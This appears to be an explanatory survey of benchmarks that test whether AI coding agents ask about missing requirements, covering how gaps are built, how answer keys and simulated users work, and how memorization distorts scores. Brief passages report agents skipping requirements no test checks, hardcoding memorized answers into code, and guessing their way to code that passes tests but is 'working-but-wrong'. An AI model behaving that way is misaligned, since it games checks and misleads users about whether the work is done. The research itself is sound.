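# Measuring whether AI coding agents ask for missing requirements, and what the questions cost

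## What is tested, and why passing tests does not show it

A coding agent is a language model that writes or changes code, alone or through software that lets it use tools. People tend to give such agents short instructions that leave out things the finished program depends on. Researchers have built benchmarks to measure whether an agent notices the omissions, how many of them it asks about, and how much back-and-forth the questions take. A small example of the kind of request at issue:

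> Write a function that sorts the list of orders by amount.

The request sounds complete, but it leaves four things open: whether the order is ascending or descending, whether the amounts are numbers or text, how to arrange orders with equal amounts, and what to return for an empty list. Each of these is a missing premise, a specific requirement absent from the request, and a request with such gaps is an underspecified task. Both of these Python programs do what the request says:

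```python
def sort_ascending(orders):
    return sorted(orders, key=lambda o: o["amount"])

def sort_descending(orders):
    if not orders:
        return None
    by_value = sorted(orders, key=lambda o: float(o["amount"]))
    return by_value[::-1]
```

Suppose four orders have amounts stored as text: A is "15", B is "200", C is "9" and D is "15". `sort_ascending` compares the amounts character by character and returns A, D, B, C. `sort_descending` converts the amounts to numbers, puts the largest first, and returns B, D, A, C. The programs differ on all four premises.

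| Missing premise | `sort_ascending` | `sort_descending` |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Smallest first | Largest first |
| Type of the amounts | Takes them as they come, here as text | Converts them to numbers |
| Equal amounts | Keeps the original order (A before D) | Reverses it (D before A) |
| Empty list | Returns an empty list | Returns `None`, Python's "no value" |

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption as a choice that the prompt does not state, that the code acts on, and that has at least one alternative which also satisfies the prompt but behaves differently on some permitted input. All four rows fit this definition. In a benchmark of 180 programs that language models wrote from ambiguous prompts, Wu found at least two such assumptions in every program and 3.8 on average. Even a short program can contain several. GPT-4o wrote seven lines containing four assumptions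 when asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. One was that the user wanted the numbers' positions rather than the numbers themselves.

### Guess, state an assumption, or ask

An agent that receives the sorting request can guess a direction and hand over the code without comment, write the same code and add a note that it put the largest amounts first, or ask before writing anything. A guess takes none of the user's time unless it turns out wrong, a note takes some reading and perhaps a correction, and a question makes the user wait and answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write up the findings, sorts replies into the same three groups: asked, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of recognizing the ambiguity. The reply looks the same whether the agent saw the gap and silently picked an answer or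 never saw it.

Models differ in how they handle missing requirements. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 recent models on 86 everyday tasks, such as travel planning. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models often filled the gaps without asking or telling the user. These were not coding tasks, so the differences may not carry over to coding agents.

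An agent's instructions also affect whether it asks questions. The standard prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells the agent to "default to implementing with reasonable assumptions" and not to end its turn with clarifications unless truly blocked. The guide also advises developers who run evaluations to increase the model's autonomy or prompt for a "non-interactive" mode, though it says more clarification may be desirable in actual use. Settings that suit an ordinary benchmark may therefore be wrong for a user whose request is incomplete.

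The newer guidance in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* leans toward the middle option. Its sample prompts have the model state reasonable, reversible assumptions and carry on, stopping only for things like a significant change of scope, a concrete block, a decision the user has to make, or an irreversible action. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask a question while it continues work that does not depend on the answer. Under that guidance, the sorting request probably calls for a note, since reversing a sort takes seconds. So an agent that does not ask has not necessarily made a mistake, but a benchmark that counts only questions will give it no credit for the note.

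### Why a lucky guess gets full marks

Most coding benchmarks score an agent with hidden tests. These are programs the agent never sees, which run its code and compare the output with the expected output. Suppose a user wants the largest amounts first but doesn't say so. One agent asks which order to use and, once told, writes a descending sort. Another writes the same code without asking, because descending seemed likely, and both pass. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes current benchmarks for scoring a lucky guess the same as a question.

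An agent that asks often scores lower than one that guesses. An ordinary benchmark has nobody to answer questions, so a reply that contains a question and no code fails. If the two directions are equally likely and nothing else is in doubt, guessing scores half a task on average and asking scores zero. The same incentive exists outside coding. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations behind popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for indicating uncertainty.

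Tests can also miss a wrong guess. Suppose a hidden test's only input is three orders with the amounts "90", "250" and "1000", stored as text. `sort_descending` returns 1000, 250, 90. `sort_ascending` returns the same order, because in dictionary order "1000" comes before "250" and "250" before "90". Both pass, but one of them will sort other data in the wrong order for the user. Wu calls code that passes its tests but violates what the developer meant "working-but-wrong". *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing coding benchmarks, notes that agents may recognize an implicit requirement and still skip it, since rewards based on tests give no credit for behavior that no test checks.

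Widely used benchmarks have had these faults. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 of its problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for functionality that the problem description did not mention. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 solved the task anyway, but its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history rather than asking about it or guessing.

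OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken in SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. In some, the prompt left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced and an agent could not reasonably infer. In others, the tests covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

A failed test is also ambiguous, because the agent may have understood the request but built the software badly. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures understanding and building separately, using 100 tasks drawn from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork. The agent first questions a simulated client. Then one run builds the software from that conversation, while a separate run answers questions about what the client wants. In the October 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions about the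 client's wishes but passed all the tests on only 67% of the tasks. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since a single wrong detail fails a whole task while the questions allow partial credit. Across the nine models tested, the two scores had a correlation of 0.89, so pass rates do give some indication of understanding. But *SWE-Clar* gave the agents a client to question and told them to ask, which the usual benchmark does not do.

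### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory requirements

The sorting request is mainly missing information, because it doesn't specify a direction. A request can also have ambiguous wording, such as "amount", which might mean the price of an order or the number of items in it. Or it can contradict itself, as when the user writes "largest first" but attaches an example that runs from smallest to largest. The agent has to ask for a value when information is missing, which reading the user meant when the wording is ambiguous, and which statement to ignore when two conflict.

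Some gaps are also easier to turn into a question than others. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of underspecified instructions for operating software systems, found that agents asked readily when an instruction left out its target. The proposed explanation is that the agent can see the candidates and ask which failed workspace or branch the user means, whereas a vague intent gives it no candidates to choose from. When the intent was vaguest, agents guessed or put the task off. If the explanation is right, "ascending or descending?" is one of the easiest questions for an agent to ask, and clarifying "make the order list more useful" is much harder.

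### Recall, precision, turns and pass@k

To score the questions themselves, a benchmark needs an answer key and a simulated user. The key lists the items missing from a task and the reply to each, and the simulated user is a program or language model that gives those replies. Suppose the key for the sorting request lists its four missing premises, and the agent asks which direction to sort in, what to return for an empty list, and whether to write a log file.

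Recall is the share of items in the key that the agent asks about or gets resolved, here two out of four. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target an item in the key, here two out of three, because the log file is not in the key. An agent can raise its recall by asking about everything, but this lowers its precision.

A clarification turn is one exchange in which the agent asks and the user replies. Three questions take one turn if the agent sends them together and three turns if it sends them one at a time, so the number of turns and the number of questions are separate burdens.

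Pass@k evaluates the code by the share of tasks for which at least one of the agent's k attempts passes all the tests. Guessing is more likely to succeed when k is larger. An agent that flips a coin for the sort direction on each attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of getting it right at pass@1, and a 7 in 8 chance of getting it right at least once at pass@3.

### From Wu's proposal to HumanEvalComm

The argument that code-writing models should ask questions goes back at least to Wu (2023), in *Large Language Models Should Ask Clarifying Questions to Increase Confidence*. Wu noted that top software engineers often ask clarifying questions, while researchers judged models on code produced from a one-off description. He proposed pairing a "coder" model with a "communicator" model that reviews the description and the draft code, asks the user questions and passes the answers back. Wu demonstrated this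 on a single example, a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, with ChatGPT 3.5 in both roles. The communicator's top question, about negative inputs, was sensible. It also produced more than twenty others, including some as remote as concurrency and deployment, which is a lot to ask a user who wants a few lines of code. Wu took no measurements, but called for a benchmark of blurred descriptions that hide critical information.

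Wu and Fard (2024) built the benchmark *HumanEvalComm* from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems with tests. They altered the descriptions by hand to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, or to combine two of these faults. This produced 762 altered problems and took about 130 hours, including review. The model under test could either write code or ask clarifying questions. If it asked, GPT-3.5 graded the questions and answered them from the original description, and the model then wrote its code.

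The table shows how the three basic alterations changed one problem, a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and how ChatGPT 3.5 performed on all problems altered the same way. Its pass@1 on the original problems was 65.6%.

| Alteration | Example | Replies without code | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Incremented by 1" becomes "incremented by a number" | 5.8% | 33.8% |
| Inconsistent | The text says 1, but the sample outputs add 2 | 5.8% | 53.3% |
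| Incomplete | The sentence breaks off after "incremented" and the samples are gone | 31.7% | 28.0% |

Pass rates are a weak measure of asking, even in a benchmark built to test it. ChatGPT passed more than half of the inconsistent problems, though it almost always replied with only code. The ambiguous example has a different flaw, because its sample outputs still add 1 to each number and a reader can work out the rule without asking. Wu and Fard note that cutting "sort the array descendingly" to "sort the array" may not prompt a question either, since the test examples can reveal the direction. They instead wrote "descendingly or ascendingly" into the description, which makes the gap obvious but is less like what a real user would type.

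Across five models and all the alterations, more than 60% of the replies were code. The share of replies without code, which Wu and Fard call the communication rate, ranged from 4.8% for CodeQwen1.5 Chat to 37.9% for DeepSeek Chat. In a separate trial, they deleted half of each description at random, and ChatGPT still wrote code about 95% of the time. These models were GPT-3.5 and open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

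The paper also tests a remedy, an agent named Okanagan that drafts code, can ask questions about it, and then revises it. Using ChatGPT as its model, Okanagan raised the communication rate from 14.2% to 72.7% and pass@1 on the altered problems from 31.3% to 39.6%. But pass@1 on the original, complete problems fell from 65.6% to 27.5%. Okanagan sometimes asked questions about those problems too, and the scoring counted only code in the initial response.

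The measures of communication were rough. The communication rate counts any reply that is not purely code, including one in which CodeLlama missed a contradiction in a problem about the area of a triangle and just explained its code. The other measure, the good question rate, relies on quality labels from GPT-3.5, which was more generous than the graduate students who checked them. Rewording the initial prompt raised ChatGPT's rate from 13.4% to 36.2%. For four of the five models, GPT-3.5 also supplied the missing requirement after roughly a third or more of the sampled replies that contained no question, which may have inflated those models' pass rates.

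Even with a perfect grader, HumanEvalComm would not have measured which premises an agent asked about or how many rounds of questions it needed. Each reply got one label for all its questions together: "good" if they would recover all the missing information, "fair" if they were reasonable but incomplete. For the sorting request, an agent that asked only about direction and one that asked about direction, ties and the empty list would both be "fair", with no record of which premises each had found. The benchmark also allowed only one round of questions, so it could not distinguish an agent that settles everything in one exchange from one that needs four. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) describes HumanEvalComm as focused on the binary capability of asking. ClarEval and ClarifyCodeBench, both from 2026, also score how efficiently an agent asks.

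## How a complete task is made incomplete, and how the answer key is written

Benchmarks of clarification usually start from a complete task and remove part of it. The builders then know what is missing and what the right reply is, and the original tests still work. Suppose the full version of the sorting request is "sort the orders by amount, largest first". Deleting "largest first" produces the test item. The answer key has one entry, which lists the sort direction as the missing requirement and "largest first" as the reply. The hidden tests still check for a descending sort.

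The hard part is choosing what to delete. If the deleted words were redundant, an agent can write the right program without asking about them, but it will lose points for not asking.

### Rewriting the task with a model

ClarEval, from March 2026, uses 150 programming problems from HumanEval and 600 from LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming-contest problems. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 750 problems in three ways, which gave 2,250 test items.

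| Type | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | "Given a list of integers, return the sum of all even numbers." | "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." |
| Missing premises | "Find the shortest palindrome that starts with the given string." | "Write a function that finds a palindrome using the given string." |
| Ambiguous terminology | "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key." | "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'." |

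For a missing goal, GPT-4o was instructed to keep the description of the data and replace the task with a vague request. For missing premises, it was instructed to keep the goal and remove the constraints that make the solution unique, such as the sort order or the treatment of duplicates. For ambiguous terminology, it was instructed to replace technical terms with everyday ones and leave the logic unchanged. The answer key came from another prompt, which called for a comparison of the original and incomplete versions and a list of what an agent would need to ask. Each entry pairs a short trigger, such as "Sort Order", with the matching detail from the original.

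Three senior software engineers checked that nobody could solve the task without making assumptions, that the request resembled something a user might write, and that the answer key matched the original. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Li and colleagues discarded or rewrote about 12% of the raw items.

Two experts also rated how natural 50 ClarEval items sounded, alongside real queries from the programming site Stack Overflow, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the ClarEval items averaged 4.12 and the real queries 4.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is decent evidence that the items are worded naturally. But people on Stack Overflow write to strangers who cannot see their code, so they may leave out different things than they would in a request to a coding agent.

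The "organize" example shows a problem that the review did not fix. Li and colleagues count GPT-5 Coder as succeeding because it asked whether to sort in ascending or descending order, and CodeLlama-70B as failing because it sorted in ascending order without asking. But the original request, as they print it, doesn't give a direction either. Python's `sorted` also uses ascending order by default, so CodeLlama's program does what the original request said.

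### Deleting one fact at a time

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two PhD students edit LiveCodeBench problems by hand, using only deletions. The students identified the facts in each problem that determined the program's behavior and removed one to three of them. Each deleted fact became one question and one answer in the key, and the answer came directly from the deleted text, so the key covers only information that was in the original problem.

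The students worked independently at first, then reviewed each other's edits and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They checked that the shortened text still read naturally, that a reader could not reliably fill the gap from what was left, and that the question and answer were enough to restore the original meaning. The benchmark, released in July 2026, has 419 tasks. Of these, 199 have one gap, 169 have two and 51 have three, for a total of 690. Fang and colleagues sort the gaps into ten types, of which terminology and output format are the most common.

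| Type | What an agent might need to ask |
|---|---|
| Terminology | What does each symbol in the grid stand for? |
| Behavior | Should the operation change the original object or return a new one? |
| Edge cases | What should the program return if there is no valid solution? |
| Indices and ranges | Does counting start at 0 or 1, and does a range include its endpoints? |
| Ordering and atomicity | Do the updates happen one by one or all at once? |
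| Output format | Does each answer go on its own line? |
| Comparison rules | Which item comes first when two have the same score? |
| Units | Is the result in seconds or minutes? |
| Collection semantics | What makes an item count as active? |
| Numerical precision | How many decimal places should the program print? |

Most of these would fall under missing premises in ClarEval. The finer list can show which kinds of gap an agent overlooks. In the sorting request, for example, how to treat equal amounts is a comparison rule, and how to handle an empty list is an edge case.

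### Using trial runs to see what matters

Unlike these two methods, *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether each deletion makes a difference, by running agents on the shortened tasks. The benchmark takes long tasks from three existing ones: TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; SWE-Bench Pro; and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of outside tools. Agents did reasonably well on the chosen tasks when given full instructions, so a later failure was more likely to come from the missing information.

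They divide information into four categories. The goal is what to produce, constraints are the rules and thresholds, inputs are the files or data sources, and context is background knowledge, such as who "the team" is. The model Gemini 3 Flash picks out pieces of each instruction that could go. It scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality, meaning whether a wrong value would make the task fail, and for guessability, meaning whether the agent could recover the right value. The priority of a piece is

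priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The required name of an output file is critical and impossible to guess, so it gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing the folder gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

These scores are only a model's predictions. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents several times on each shortened task and classified the task by the results. The final benchmark has 285 items.

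| Category | Result of the trial runs | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro | TheAgentCompany | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 50 | 31 | 40 | 121 |
| Divergent | Some runs succeeded, and the end results varied | 30 | 34 | 30 | 94 |
| Benign | Every run reached the same successful result | 20 | 35 | 15 | 70 |

So about a quarter of the items need no question, at least for the agents in the trials. Pu and colleagues chose these proportions, so the table does not show how often a deletion matters in general. The raw results for TheAgentCompany are more informative. Of 233 candidate items, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 15 were benign. Pu and colleagues removed the other 18 because the deletion had turned them into new tasks. For example, if the ages are deleted from a request for all users aged 18 to 34, it becomes a valid request for all users,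 and an agent has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

One weakness of trial runs is that an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the gap. Even with complete instructions, the five models solved only 45% to 63% of the outcome-critical tasks from TheAgentCompany within three attempts. Another weakness is that a gap may be critical for one model but not for another. Without asking anyone, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical items from SWE-Bench Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 26% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

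How the information is removed also matters. One task is to format a spreadsheet with sky-blue headers and horizontally centered cells. Deleting "horizontally centered" left the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is so odd that a careful reader would notice something was missing. Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague phrases, such as "a specific shade of blue". This made 173 TheAgentCompany items outcome-critical, compared with 146 for deletion. They suggest that vague phrases lead agents to confidently make wrong assumptions, whereas a missing detail may prompt a question. A benchmark built by deletion may therefore make gaps easier to notice than in a request that was vague from the start.

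### Which gaps deserve a question

A benchmark should count a missed question against an agent only if the missing requirement changes which program is correct, the remaining text doesn't settle it, no sensible default fills it, and the model doesn't remember the original problem. HiL-Bench has a similar standard for its blockers, which an agent must resolve before it can do the task correctly.

Some facts can be removed from a task without changing the correct program. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, had GPT-5 mini remove one requirement at a time from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench problems. In a problem about the shortest trip through a set of cities, it deleted the maximum length of a road. The correct formula is the same with or without the limit, and Python's integers can be any size, so asking about it would have wasted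 the user's time. One model solved the problem only after the deletion. Akli and colleagues think the limit, together with a note about overflow, had led the model to the wrong formula.

A model can write a program several times and produce versions that all behave the same way, even when the task has a gap that matters. Comparing versions to find such gaps therefore misses many of them, as Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They gave three models problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, that had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Over ten attempts, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the problems, depending on the model and the type of fault. On 23% to 55% of the problems, the model settled on one wrong reading. LHAW's trials are less prone to this error because they compare each result with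 the known right one.

It can be hard to tell whether the remaining text still supplies the deleted information. One ClarifyCodeBench problem starts with a stack of 100 cards, each labeled 0. Each command either puts a numbered card on top or removes the top card and prints its number. Fang and colleagues deleted a sentence saying that "the stack always has at least one card". But the problem still says that there are at most 100 commands, so even if every command removes a card, there is one left for the last command to take. In ordinary software, a careful engineer would ask what to do when someone tries to remove a card from an empty stack. Here, an engineer who does the arithmetic has no reason to ask, and would be scored as missing a question under this key.

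Fang and colleagues present the example because a model failed it after the deletion. Its program began with `stack = []`, an empty stack, instead of the correct `stack = [0] * 100`. The remaining text still mentioned the 100 starting cards, so the failure looks more like careless reading than a failure to ask, though the deleted sentence might have served as a reminder.

In another of their examples, the program has to find a shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The students deleted a sample showing that ABC should become ABCBA, but here too the text still asked for a "shortest palindrome". The model then wrote a program that appends the whole string in reverse, giving ABCCBA, which is one letter too long.

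The remaining example is more convincing. A man on a grid can kick down walls up to two cells away, and the deleted rule lets him kick even when some of those cells are off the map. A programmer could reasonably assume the opposite, which would give a different answer on some maps. Three examples are too few to estimate how many of the 690 gaps are genuine, but the deletions lowered every tested model's pass rate, so presumably a good share of them matter.

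LHAW has at least one similar case. The original instruction was to calculate each employee's total earnings from attendance and salary files and create a payroll spreadsheet. After the deletion, the agent is supposed to ask what to calculate, but the instruction still names the files and specifies columns called "Name" and "Total Earnings".

Contest problems often repeat a rule in the description, the constraints and the worked examples. Across the ten models that Akli and colleagues tested, removing one requirement lowered pass@1 by 11.8 points on HumanEval, whose descriptions are short, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench drop is small partly because gains and losses cancel out. On average, about 39 of its 1,055 problems went from pass to fail for each model, and 29 went from fail to pass. ClarEval takes most of its problems from LiveCodeBench, and ClarifyCodeBench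 takes all of them, but their builders tried to remove information more thoroughly. For example, ClarEval's method calls for deleting every mention of a premise.

Whether a missing detail has a safe default is more a matter of opinion. Fang and colleagues say that "the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B, but few engineers would stop to ask which. Someone sorting records by ID number can also safely assume ascending order. But a shop owner sorting customer orders by amount may well want the largest first, so the direction is a fair question. Because the same missing detail can belong in one answer key and not in another, a reviewer has to know something about how people use the software.

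An answer key that lists only the deletions will also miss any gaps in the original problem. Richter and Papadakis describe an MBPP problem that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types, including whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number, a restriction the description does not mention. If a benchmark builder deleted some other fact from this problem, an agent could ask whether decimals count and get no credit, even though passing the tests depends on the answer. LHAW's SWE-Bench Pro items carry some of this risk, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Pu and colleagues reduced the risk by keeping only tasks that all their reference models could solve.

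### When the model remembers the original

HumanEval and LiveCodeBench are public, so a model may have seen a problem in training and already know the deleted fact. This can distort its score in either direction. The model may write the correct program without asking, which looks like a missed question followed by a lucky guess, or it may ask about exactly the missing fact, which looks like skill at spotting gaps. Fang and colleagues raise this issue and say that their results may overestimate how well some models handle ambiguity.

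There is good evidence that models remember public problems. Akli and colleagues cite earlier work that found 8% to 18% of HumanEval in training datasets. In their own tests, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3% on HumanEval with reworded descriptions, but 89.0% when GPT-5 mini also replaced the names of functions and variables with vaguer ones. Akli and colleagues read this kind of drop as a sign of memorization, though a function's name can also help by describing what it does.

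Evidence from outside these benchmarks is more direct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) tested three low-cost models on Project Euler, a series of mathematical programming puzzles. The models sometimes wrote an answer directly into the code instead of writing code to calculate it. Those answers were right 44.3% of the time for the first 100 puzzles, which people discuss widely online, and 0.1% of the time from puzzle 401 on.

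Some stronger models can reproduce much longer passages. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build whole programs from specifications based on public code repositories, then measured what share of the 12-token sequences in the new code also appeared in the original. For Claude Fable 5, the share was more than half on 30 tasks and more than three quarters on 13. Claude Opus 5 exceeded half on 25 tasks, while eight other models never did. Memorization may therefore affect some models' clarification scores much more than others'.

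One way to check whether a model has memorized a problem is to cut the description short and see whether the model can finish it. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) ran this test on ten problems from a public library of constraint puzzles. GPT-4 and Claude 4 completed roughly four each, and DeepSeek-R1 completed six, one of them possibly by chance. Anyone building a clarification benchmark could run the same test on the source problems before deleting requirements from them.

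Another remedy is to use only problems published after the model's training data ends. *ELABORATION* (2025) compared contest problems from before and after that date, and GPT-4o solved 50.6% of the older ones but 38.7% of the newer ones. Richter and Papadakis restricted LiveCodeBench to 182 problems published after January 1, 2025, the cutoff for the models they tested. This protection is temporary, because models released in late 2026 may well have seen those problems. Changing the requirement before hiding it would work for longer. For instance, "largest first" in the public version could become "smallest first" in the hidden requirement, and a model that relied on its memory would then write the wrong program.

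### How real requests are incomplete

People do not write a complete specification and then delete a sentence. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) took the 718 opening requests in an earlier version of that collection that described a programming task in the user's own words, and compared them with 1,229 problem descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

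In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with minor extras such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. A typical user might report that the server crashes on empty input and tell the agent to fix it, without saying what should happen instead, how to reproduce the crash or which version is running. So real requests tend to lack whole kinds of information, whereas a ClarifyCodeBench task lacks one to three facts and keeps the rest of a detailed description.

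Many of those omissions have little effect. Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests and tested seven models, whose solve rates fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. They then removed one kind of information at a time and tested four of the models. For bug fixes, leaving out the desired behavior lowered the solve rate by 8.0 points. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's system and the minor extras lowered it by 1.8 points altogether, and none of those removals caused a statistically significant drop. For new features, leaving out the user's reason for wanting the feature lowered the solve rate by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one model. Rewriting the tasks in a casual style made little difference. The tests did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5,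 which might recover more of the missing information or need less of it.

These results suggest that a realistic key for a bug report would start with the desired behavior. For the crash on empty input, the agent should find out whether the user wants an empty result or an error message. The version number probably does not belong in the key, even though it is missing too.

An agent working on a real project can also look for answers in the existing code. If every other function in the project returns an empty list when it has no data, the agent can reasonably do the same. The contest problems in ClarEval and ClarifyCodeBench have no project to search, so asking is the only way to be sure. This makes them simpler to score, but they can't test whether an agent knows when to look something up instead of asking.

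When a gap is made by deleting a requirement, the deleted text supplies the answer. But Kim and colleagues note that real users may leave out the desired behavior because they have not worked it out. A developer who asks for a fix to a crash may never have thought about what an empty input should produce. A useful question might then lay out the options and their consequences. The developer may reply, "I don't know, what do you suggest?", which an answer key made from deleted sentences does not cover.

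## The simulated user, and how questions are matched to the answer key

Suppose an agent receives the sorting request and asks, "Should the largest amounts come first?" In a benchmark, a program or a language model decides whether this question asks for something in the answer key, sends a reply, and records a hit or a miss. A mistake here affects the agent's code as well as its score for asking, because the agent bases the code on the reply.

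### From question to reply

ClarEval answers the model's questions from a lookup table. For example, a question that matches the trigger "Sort Order" gets the prepared reply "Sort in descending order" and counts as a hit. A question that matches no trigger gets the reply "I don't have specific requirements for that; please follow standard best practices." The conversation ends when the agent writes code, or after five turns. The table never changes, so every model that asks the same question gets the same reply.

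In ClarifyCodeBench, Fang and colleagues instruct the model under test to send either finished code or exactly one question, and they treat anything that isn't code as a question. GPT-4o compares the question with the task's key questions three times, and a majority vote determines whether it matches. If it does, the model under test gets the deleted fact. Otherwise, it gets a default reply that there is no ambiguity on that point.

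In HiL-Bench, the agent can ask questions at any time through a tool called `ask_human`. The tool uses Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, as a judge to match each question to a blocker. Trinh and colleagues keep the model version fixed so that later researchers can repeat the test with the same judge. For each blocker, the judge has a description and several ways an agent might phrase the question. One database task, for example, calls for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". If the agent asks for the time limit, the tool returns it. If a question matches no blocker, the tool returns only "irrelevant question".

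### How accurate the matching is

To check ClarEval's lookup table, Li and colleagues sampled 200 turns from the logs of GPT-5 Coder and Claude Opus 4.1. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each question asked for missing information, based on the question's meaning rather than keywords.

| | GPT-4o: valid question | GPT-4o: not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table: hit | 84 | 2 |
| Lookup table: miss | 5 | 109 |

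The lookup and GPT-4o agreed on 193 of the 200 turns, or 96.5%. The lookup missed 5 of the 89 turns that contained a question GPT-4o considered valid, or 5.6%. Li and colleagues report these misses as 2.5% because they divide by all 200 turns. The misses typically happened when an agent used unusual wording, such as "data hygiene" for the treatment of null values.

This is a good result for such a simple method, but the comparison is with another model's judgment, not people's. The sample also came from two of the strongest models in the test, and weaker models may phrase questions in ways the keywords miss more often.

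ClarifyCodeBench compared GPT-4o's decisions with human labels and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa calculated from ClarEval's table is about 0.93. Fang and colleagues don't say how many questions people labeled, or whether GPT-4o's mistakes were mainly rejecting good questions or accepting bad ones. GPT-4o is also one of the six models they tested, so it judged its own questions.

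For HiL-Bench, two people labeled questions as relevant or irrelevant to each blocker, and a third settled disagreements. The Llama judge accepted 91% of the relevant questions (recall), and 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant (precision). Trinh and colleagues say they aimed for higher precision because rejecting valid questions would undermine the benchmark. But rejecting valid questions lowers recall, so by their reasoning the 91% matters more.

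Rejecting 9% of valid questions could substantially lower HiL-Bench's pass rates, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to complete a task. If a task has four blockers, and the agent asks one valid question about each with an independent 91% chance of acceptance, it gets all four answers only about 69% of the time (0.91⁴). It can do better by rephrasing a rejected question, if it realizes that the wording was the problem. Trinh and colleagues also reviewed the tasks on which the judge accepted fewer than 80% of valid questions, and added phrasings until it accepted more than 85%.

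In scores based on individual questions, errors of this size could reverse the order of two models a few points apart, but they can't explain a 30-point gap.

### Good questions that are not in the key

The checks above show how well the matching follows the key, but not whether the key includes every question worth asking. Suppose the key for the sorting request lists only the direction, and the agent asks how to arrange orders with equal amounts. The benchmark records a miss, even though the answer could change the output. In ClarEval's check, GPT-4o would have recorded a miss too, since it worked from the same key. HumanEvalComm's "fair" label gave such questions some recognition, but the three newer benchmarks record only hits and misses.

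Le, Le-Anh and colleagues (November 2026), in *Interactive Prompting Assistant*, counted these questions separately. Their assistant reads a request while a developer is still writing it and asks about gaps as they appear. They tested it on 100 software tasks from HiL-Bench, which had 353 blockers in total. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, first checked whether each question matched a blocker. If a question matched none, the judge used the text written so far to decide whether it asked about something still meaningfully unspecified. Questions that did were counted as "reminders", and the others as irrelevant.

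Between 36.1% and 42.9% of the questions that matched no blocker were valid reminders. The range covers three models that wrote the questions (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and two methods of deciding when to ask.

These figures don't mean that HiL-Bench wrongly rejects about 40% of unmatched questions. A reminder only had to make sense when the assistant asked it, and the developer might have answered it in the next sentence. Le and colleagues did not count reminders among questions asked after the description was complete, which is when a coding agent would normally ask. They had people check other decisions by the judge model, but report no check of the reminder label.

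Even so, how these questions are treated greatly affects the results. Le and colleagues excluded reminders when calculating precision. The table shows their figures for the assistant's main version and a rough estimate of precision if reminders counted as misses. The last column gives the precision of questions asked only after the description was complete.

| Model asking the questions | Reminders left out | Reminders counted as misses | Asked after completion |
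|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.2% | About 38% | 37.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.4% | About 37% | 39.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | About 43% | 28.3% |

Asking early looks more precise for all three models when reminders are left out, but if they are counted as misses, the advantage nearly disappears for DeepSeek and reverses for Kimi. Neither way of counting is obviously right, because a question the developer was about to answer anyway is reasonable but still an interruption.

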